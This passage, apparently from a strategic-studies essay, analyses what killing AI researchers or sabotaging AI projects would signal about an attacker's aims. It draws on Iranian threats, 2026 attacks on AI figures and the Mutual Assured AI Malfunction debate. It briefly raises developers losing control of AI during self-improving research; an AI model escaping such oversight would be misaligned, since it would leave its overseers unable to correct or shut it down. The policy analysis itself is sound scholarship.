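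By then Iran was treating data centres much as it treated the Strait of Hormuz, as something valuable to America and within Iran's reach. This is still a conditional threat with a limited aim. But even if a company had accepted the original terms in March and managed to persuade Washington to stop assassinations, by July Iran might have punished acts that those terms didn't cover.

Nobody can say whether the March threat prevented any killings. The ceasefire came a week after the deadline, and both sides had much larger reasons to agree to it.

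### Attacks by individuals in the United States

Early on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman was unharmed. According to the federal complaint, the man then walked to the company's headquarters and told security staff that he meant to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Investigators reportedly found that he was carrying the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors, and had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

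Four days earlier, someone had fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a local data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Neither attack has a reported connection to a foreign government.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at the University of Bath, sees these incidents as part of a slow escalation. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) divides such violence into attacks on infrastructure and companies and attacks on people who represent technology. Both executives and researchers have received threats, although the researchers attract less attention. Lubrano cites Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, as a precedent, because he attacked people connected with technology from 1978 to 1996. Lubrano also warns of copycats, since the man accused of attacking Altman's home allegedly wrote that he wanted to set an example for others.

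Lubrano distinguishes these attackers from the many people who oppose data centres peacefully or worry about AI for good reasons. An attacker who believes that AI development will kill everyone may want it to stop for good, whatever terms a company or government offers. That aim is unlimited, but it belongs to one person, so no government could stop the attacks by negotiating with Washington, and a rival state's intentions would not explain them.

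### When observers blame the wrong attacker

If a researcher died in an attack like the one on Altman's home during an international crisis, his government might take it for a foreign operation. Lubrano notes that analysts have often misclassified anti-technology violence, and that many listed even Kaczynski as an environmentalist. Those analysts had his writings and years to study the evidence, while a government deciding whether to continue peace talks might have a few days.

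An innocent government accused of a covert killing has no easy way to clear itself. A denial would not help much, because a guilty state would hardly admit to the killing.

The size of the AI profession makes these mistakes more likely. The earlier example of a government weighing a deal gave a 30 percent chance that its enemy had unlimited aims. Such an enemy killed scientists 80 percent of the time, and one with limited aims did so 10 percent of the time. If these are the chances of one killing in a given year, the expected number of killings is

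0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31 a year.

Suppose accidents, ordinary crime and sudden illness kill three in every 10,000 researchers each year. That is 0.03 deaths a year among 100 weapons specialists, so the chance that a given sudden death is a state killing is 0.31 / 0.34, or about 91 percent. Among 10,000 AI researchers it is three deaths a year, and the chance falls to 0.31 / 3.31, or about 9 percent.

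The figures are invented, but the contrast would hold with any plausible numbers. It is sensible for a government to suspect assassination at first when one of its few bomb designers dies suddenly, but not when the victim is one of thousands of AI researchers. The AI researcher's death should raise the government's estimate of the probability that its enemy has unlimited aims only from 30 to about 34 percent. If the government wrongly treats the death as a proven assassination, its estimate rises to 77 percent, and it rejects a deal that it should have accepted.

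Evidence about how the person died can change this calculation completely. A death from a bomb under a car, for example, is very unlikely to be an accident. The missing cause of death therefore matters a great deal in Ehsanian's case. AI researchers also often work abroad, so their own governments may have to rely on foreign police. Iran's foreign ministry was pursuing the Ehsanian case through two embassies while Iran was at war with a close ally of France.

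Observers can also mistake a state's attack for a private one. A paid local recruit, like those in the alleged Iranian plot against an Israeli scientist, could look like a lone extremist and might not know who was paying him.

Public anger about data centres could also make an attack on one harder to attribute. *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* (Warwick, 2026) reports that some Americans responded to Rezaei's latest threat by sending in the addresses of data centres they wanted Iran to hit. Most were presumably joking or venting. But if one of those sites burned during a crisis, investigators would have to consider Iran, someone Iran had paid and an angry neighbour. The American government might have to respond before it knew who was responsible.

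An official investigation may not settle the question either. Hindustan Times' *The Sudden Death of an Nvidia AI Prodigy Leaves Behind Bitter Accusations* (2026) reports that the authorities found no evidence of foul play in the death of a 32-year-old researcher, but his supporters in Silicon Valley and Bangladesh refused to accept that the case was closed. A government that already regards the investigating country as an enemy would be even harder to convince.

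## Whether attacking AI researchers would mean permanent denial

No public evidence shows that any government has killed a rival's AI researchers to slow the rival's progress in AI, so judgments about what such an attack would signal have to draw on the nuclear cases and on what strategists have written about sabotage. Killing AI researchers would probably be stronger evidence that the attacker sought permanent denial than killing a bomb designer, because a state with limited aims would have fewer reasons to do it. But the attacker might still want only to stop one project it feared and leave the rest of the country's AI alone.

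### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the best-known plan for deterring a rival's AI project by threatening to sabotage it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their plan concerns superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state with sole control of it could dominate every rival, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. They expect rivals to sabotage a project before either can happen.

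A rival would start with espionage and could then covertly sabotage the project's training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. If that was not enough, it could move to open cyberattacks and then perhaps to physical attacks on data centres. The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers deter each other because each could retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a rival attacks to stop the project, not to retaliate. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts".

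None of these steps calls for killing researchers. The proposal mostly treats scientists as people to watch. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) quotes "the professional activities of AI developers' scientists" as one of the things the proposal suggests rivals could observe. The proposal also mentions blackmailed insiders who tamper with a project. Blackmail would count as scientist targeting under Jordan and Whitlark's definition, which includes threats. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want data centres built in rural areas so that an attack on one would not kill civilians, and a state that killed researchers would be ignoring that part of the plan.

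Other strategists do list people among the possible targets. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American think tank, writes that preventive attacks could target anyone from AI researchers to investors, and he includes assassination among the possible means (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). He adds that nearly all the means are familiar from past action against nuclear programmes. The comparison with Iran is therefore less reassuring than Hendrycks and Khoja may have intended. American forces bombed facilities there, but their Israeli allies killed scientists in the same war.

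### The objections and the reply

A threat deters best when the rival knows what would trigger it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously goes too far. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact line. No rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody knows exactly how much damage would provoke a nuclear response.

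That is a fair point about threats, but a vague line is much worse for assurance. Suppose a government tells a rival's researchers only that some AI work is too dangerous. The researchers cannot tell whether they have stopped in time, so they have little reason to believe that stopping would keep them safe.

Rivals may also fail to see when someone crosses the line. Arnold notes that they can track chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. A government could overlook a breakthrough of that kind. It could also see a rival stockpiling chips for ordinary cloud computing, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack needlessly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence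 dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals include inspections to improve it. This is true, but each misreading becomes more dangerous once governments adopt a policy of attacking on warning.

Critics also fear that sabotage would escalate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, only missiles would be left as a threat, and firing them would risk nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States declared it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Hendrycks and Khoja think an agreed ladder of sabotage would reduce these dangers, because minor early steps would warn the rival before anyone took a drastic one.

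RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues made a different complaint, calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja quote this phrase and answer that it describes the bid for total dominance, and that sabotaging the bid would be self-defence. The two sides partly disagree about who the aggressor is. A coercive threat, in Schelling's sense, is not necessarily bad, since it can spare both sides a war if it comes with a believable promise to stop.

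Another, stronger objection from Rehman and colleagues is that a state that halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would apply to especially risky methods, and that a state could choose safer ones. This answer works only if the attacker would leave the safer work alone. MAIM therefore needs attackers to have limited aims and their rivals to believe this, and killing researchers would put that belief at risk.

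### How AI know-how differs from weapons know-how

Much of a bomb designer's judgement is never written down. AI researchers presumably have tacit knowledge too, such as how to keep a huge training run stable or when to abandon one. But far more of what they know is recorded in published papers, code and model weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, even if everyone who built it has gone. Wildeford and Delaney thought in April 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model's weights if it wanted to. Leading Chinese companies increasingly let people download their own models' weights.

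Unlike a finished bomb, a finished model can also help build the next one. It can write code and propose experiments, and would still do so after an attack on the people who made it. An attacker who wanted to remove the knowledge would also have to find and destroy every copy of the model.

DeepSeek's success is some evidence on the other side. Its developers credited advances in algorithm design, among other things, and such ideas still often come from people. At first, a new method may be known only to the people who found it. That advantage tends to be brief, though, because researchers publish, change jobs and work on similar problems in competing companies.

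AI research also involves more experts than bomb design. The United States had about fifty good bomb designers in the late 1980s, and Israel's list of Iranian scientists had roughly 100 names. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing the most advanced AI models, with several more in allied European countries. A field of that size could lose some of its people without losing any one skill, like the bomb programme in the earlier example, which had several experts in each specialism.

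Most AI researchers are civilians at private companies, whereas the eleven Iranian scientists Israel named had all worked for SPND. An AI engineer's work is more likely to be used in an office assistant or a search engine than in a weapon. But AI companies also supply armed forces, and Arnold notes that leading Chinese firms have close ties to the state and must assist it on demand. A rival could therefore describe these companies' staff as weapons builders, much as Israel described SPND's. If both governments regard the victims as protected civilians, however, killing them reveals more about the attacker's aims.

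Privately employed researchers can resign and do something else, as the German engineers in Cairo could. Resigning helps them only if the attacker makes clear which jobs to avoid.

The last difference is in how easily a pause could be verified. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why states accepted nuclear inspections. Nuclear plants are separate from most of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors who visited them learned little about a country's conventional military power. AI is used throughout both, often in nearly identical systems. To check what a model was for, an inspector might need to see its training data and how the state used it, which could expose trade secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

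Computing hardware is easier to check. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of equipment, housed in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. They suggest verifying where the equipment is and using AI to help inspect data centres. Inspectors might then be able to confirm a pause in the largest training runs, though not a pause in research.

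### What happens when AI does the research

People are also doing a shrinking share of AI research. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, and Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025 that most companies building the most advanced models were planning for an intelligence recursion. They quote OpenAI's Sam Altman on the possibility of doing a decade of research in a year, or even a month.

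The more of the work AI does, the less research an attack on researchers would deny a company. Suppose, using invented figures, that people do 80 percent of a company's research and an attack removes 5 percent of its researchers. If the loss is proportional, the company loses 4 percent of its research effort. If people do only 20 percent of the work, it loses 1 percent. Colleagues would make up part of the loss in either case.

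The signal would not weaken in the same way, because what a killing reveals about a rival does not depend much on how many weeks of work the victim's employer lost. The signal could even become stronger. A state that wants only a delay has less reason to kill anyone if the killing causes almost no delay, so a government might conclude that its attacker wanted something more. But a state seeking permanent denial would also gain little from the killing, and would do better to target computing hardware. If neither kind of state has a good strategic reason to kill researchers, revenge or a wish to frighten people becomes a more likely explanation.

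Automation also makes such a killing harder to justify under MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous research as the red line. Once a project crosses that line, people are no longer doing the research, so killing them would not stop it. To have much effect, the attack would have to come earlier, while people were still doing ordinary AI research and the danger was less certain. The victim's government could then fairly say that its researchers had crossed no line.

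A few people may nevertheless go on directing the work, and their decisions could become the main constraint on its speed. Imagine a project in which human decisions take up 20 percent of the time and AI makes the other 80 percent ten times faster. The project now takes

0.2 + 0.8 / 10 = 0.28

of the original time. Human decisions account for 0.2 / 0.28 of that, or about 71 percent. People would be doing no more than before, but much more of the work would be waiting for them. AI could take over the experiments long before anyone let it decide which problems a company should work on.

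This is a good reason not to treat people as irrelevant, but only weak evidence that killing them could deny a country AI. The code, the weights and colleagues who knew the plans would remain. If the companies' plans for recursive self-improvement succeed, AI will also take over much of the work of directing the research.

Some of the people who remain would supervise the AI. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that human oversight would be minimal during an intelligence recursion, and that the developers could lose control. An attacker who shared that fear would increase the danger by killing people who might notice the problem and shut the system down.

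### Why it would look like permanent denial

Iran could promise not to build a nuclear weapon without giving up anything it said it wanted, but no government could make a similar promise about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend to regard AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon. Vaynman and Volpe compare advanced AI to electricity and the internet. If a foreign state killed people who built general AI models, their government would see the killings as an attack on its future medicine and industry as well as its future weapons. If the attacker objected to the underlying technology, the government could not end the attacks by giving up the weapons alone.

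Some Iranians drew this kind of conclusion from the damage to Sharif University's AI centre. Iran's leaders had long said the same about the killing of nuclear scientists, but in those cases Israel could point to a possible bomb. An attacker that killed AI researchers would find it harder to point to a single forbidden object.

AI researchers would also have no recognised limit to stay within. Wildeford and Delaney observe that the world treats training AI models as normal and legitimate but regards missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect those norms to change as governments grasp the danger. Until then, a researcher could be killed for work that thousands of others do openly, and the survivors would have no clear idea what to stop doing.

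The likely motive for such an attack also suggests that the aim would be permanent denial. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to deny rivals artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human abilities. Such a war would stem from Fearon's commitment problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja apply to superintelligence when they write that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use it peacefully. An attacker who believed this would distrust the rival's next project as much as the last one, whatever the rival promised.

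How far the attacker would go depends on what it thinks it stands to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AGI could do this, because a well-prepared nuclear power can hide its missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, use decoys, and find other ways to deliver a bomb if someone builds a perfect missile defence. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state could lose the AI race without facing conquest, and would have much less need to deny its rival AI permanently. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A government trying to interpret a killing should therefore look at what the attacker's leaders had been saying. If they had described losing the race as the end of their country, it would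 be far more plausible that they sought permanent denial.

### Why the aim could still be limited

An attacker could make a demand that its rival could meet. For example, it could demand that the rival halt one project to automate AI research and let inspectors confirm the halt, but allow it to keep all its other AI. Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to hold off destabilising projects for "some years", until states can agree on something more stable. On that description, the aim is delay. A government that killed people working on such a project might be acting brutally and illegally, but it could still say what would end the attacks.

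Close races also give a state with limited aims a reason to want a short delay. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in April 2025. A state in that position might want only to catch up, and its rival could accept that. According to War on the Rocks, Israel has often used assassination for "delaying or forestalling adversarial scientific developments". Delaying and forestalling are different aims, and a single killing is consistent with either.

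Killing a handful of researchers would also have no realistic chance of achieving permanent denial. An attacker would know that thousands of others could continue the work, that copies of the models existed, and that AI was doing more of the research each month. An attacker who sought permanent denial would therefore have to be either badly mistaken or starting a much larger campaign. Tobey argues that killing nuclear scientists can at most delay a programme, and this argument applies more strongly to AI.

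Killing AI researchers could not achieve permanent denial, but governments do attempt things that cannot work, so futility does not rule out that aim. A conditional demand would point to a limited aim only if the attacker actually made one. If a state warned a particular project, named its terms and attacked only that project's staff, a limited aim would be the natural reading. Permanent denial would be the better explanation if it killed university teachers and engineers at unrelated companies, because the victims would have nothing in common except their ability to build AI.

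A covert killing would give the victim's government little evidence about the attacker's aims. In their edited collection, Kreps and colleagues include assassination among the attacks that could stay hidden. Secrecy might protect the attacker from retaliation, but a state that denies the killing cannot easily explain what would prevent another. Even then, the victim's government could reasonably accept a deal if it judged the risk of further attacks low enough.

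### What a bargain could still cover

An agreement to slow or limit AI could cover computing power, particular training runs and the people who do the work. Killing a researcher would damage some parts of the agreement more than others.

Limits on computing power would survive attacks on researchers best. The attacks would not affect the chips, and inspectors could count them without learning who used them. Two governments that deeply distrusted each other might still agree to disclose where their largest data centres were and how much computing power they contained. The attacks would mainly damage trust in the inspectors, because the victim's government might suspect them of looking for the next target.

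A promise to halt a particular training run could survive too. If the other side broke the agreement, the developer could easily restart the run from a saved copy of the model, so it would risk less by complying. But a halt is harder to verify than a number of chips, because inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing and might need engineers to explain it. After a killing, a government would be reluctant to let those engineers meet foreigners.

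To make restraint easier to check, Vaynman and Volpe suggest a less intrusive approach, in which leading states and companies agree to make military AI look different from civilian AI, perhaps by using separate hardware or putting technical markers in military systems. This would also make a limited demand easier to state, because a government could object to a rival's military systems without appearing to object to AI as a whole. Companies would have to cooperate, and they might refuse if identifying their military work also identified the staff who did it.

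Attacks would most damage agreements about staff. A government might otherwise offer interviews with researchers, exchanges between laboratories or a list of people working on a sensitive project. Iran hid most of its surviving nuclear scientists after June 2025, and a state that lost AI researchers would probably hide the rest. It might also stop them from publishing or travelling to conferences. Rivals would lose one of the sources of information that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want them to use, and would be more likely to misjudge how far a project had got.

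Hiding people could look threatening. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state hardens its AI development and refuses demands for transparency, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. A government that had just lost several researchers might take both steps only to protect the rest. The attacker could then treat these precautions as proof that its attack was justified.

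Resilience would carry less of this risk. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making American AI resilient enough to withstand an attack. A research team could become more resilient by sharing knowledge widely, so that no project depended on one person's memory. A state could pursue resilience openly, and it would give a rival less reason to harm anyone.

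Mazarr, another RAND researcher, proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, but thinks the promises could be a basis for further measures. To reassure researchers, such a promise would have to cover covert killings explicitly, which the June 2026 memorandum between Iran and the United States did not do.
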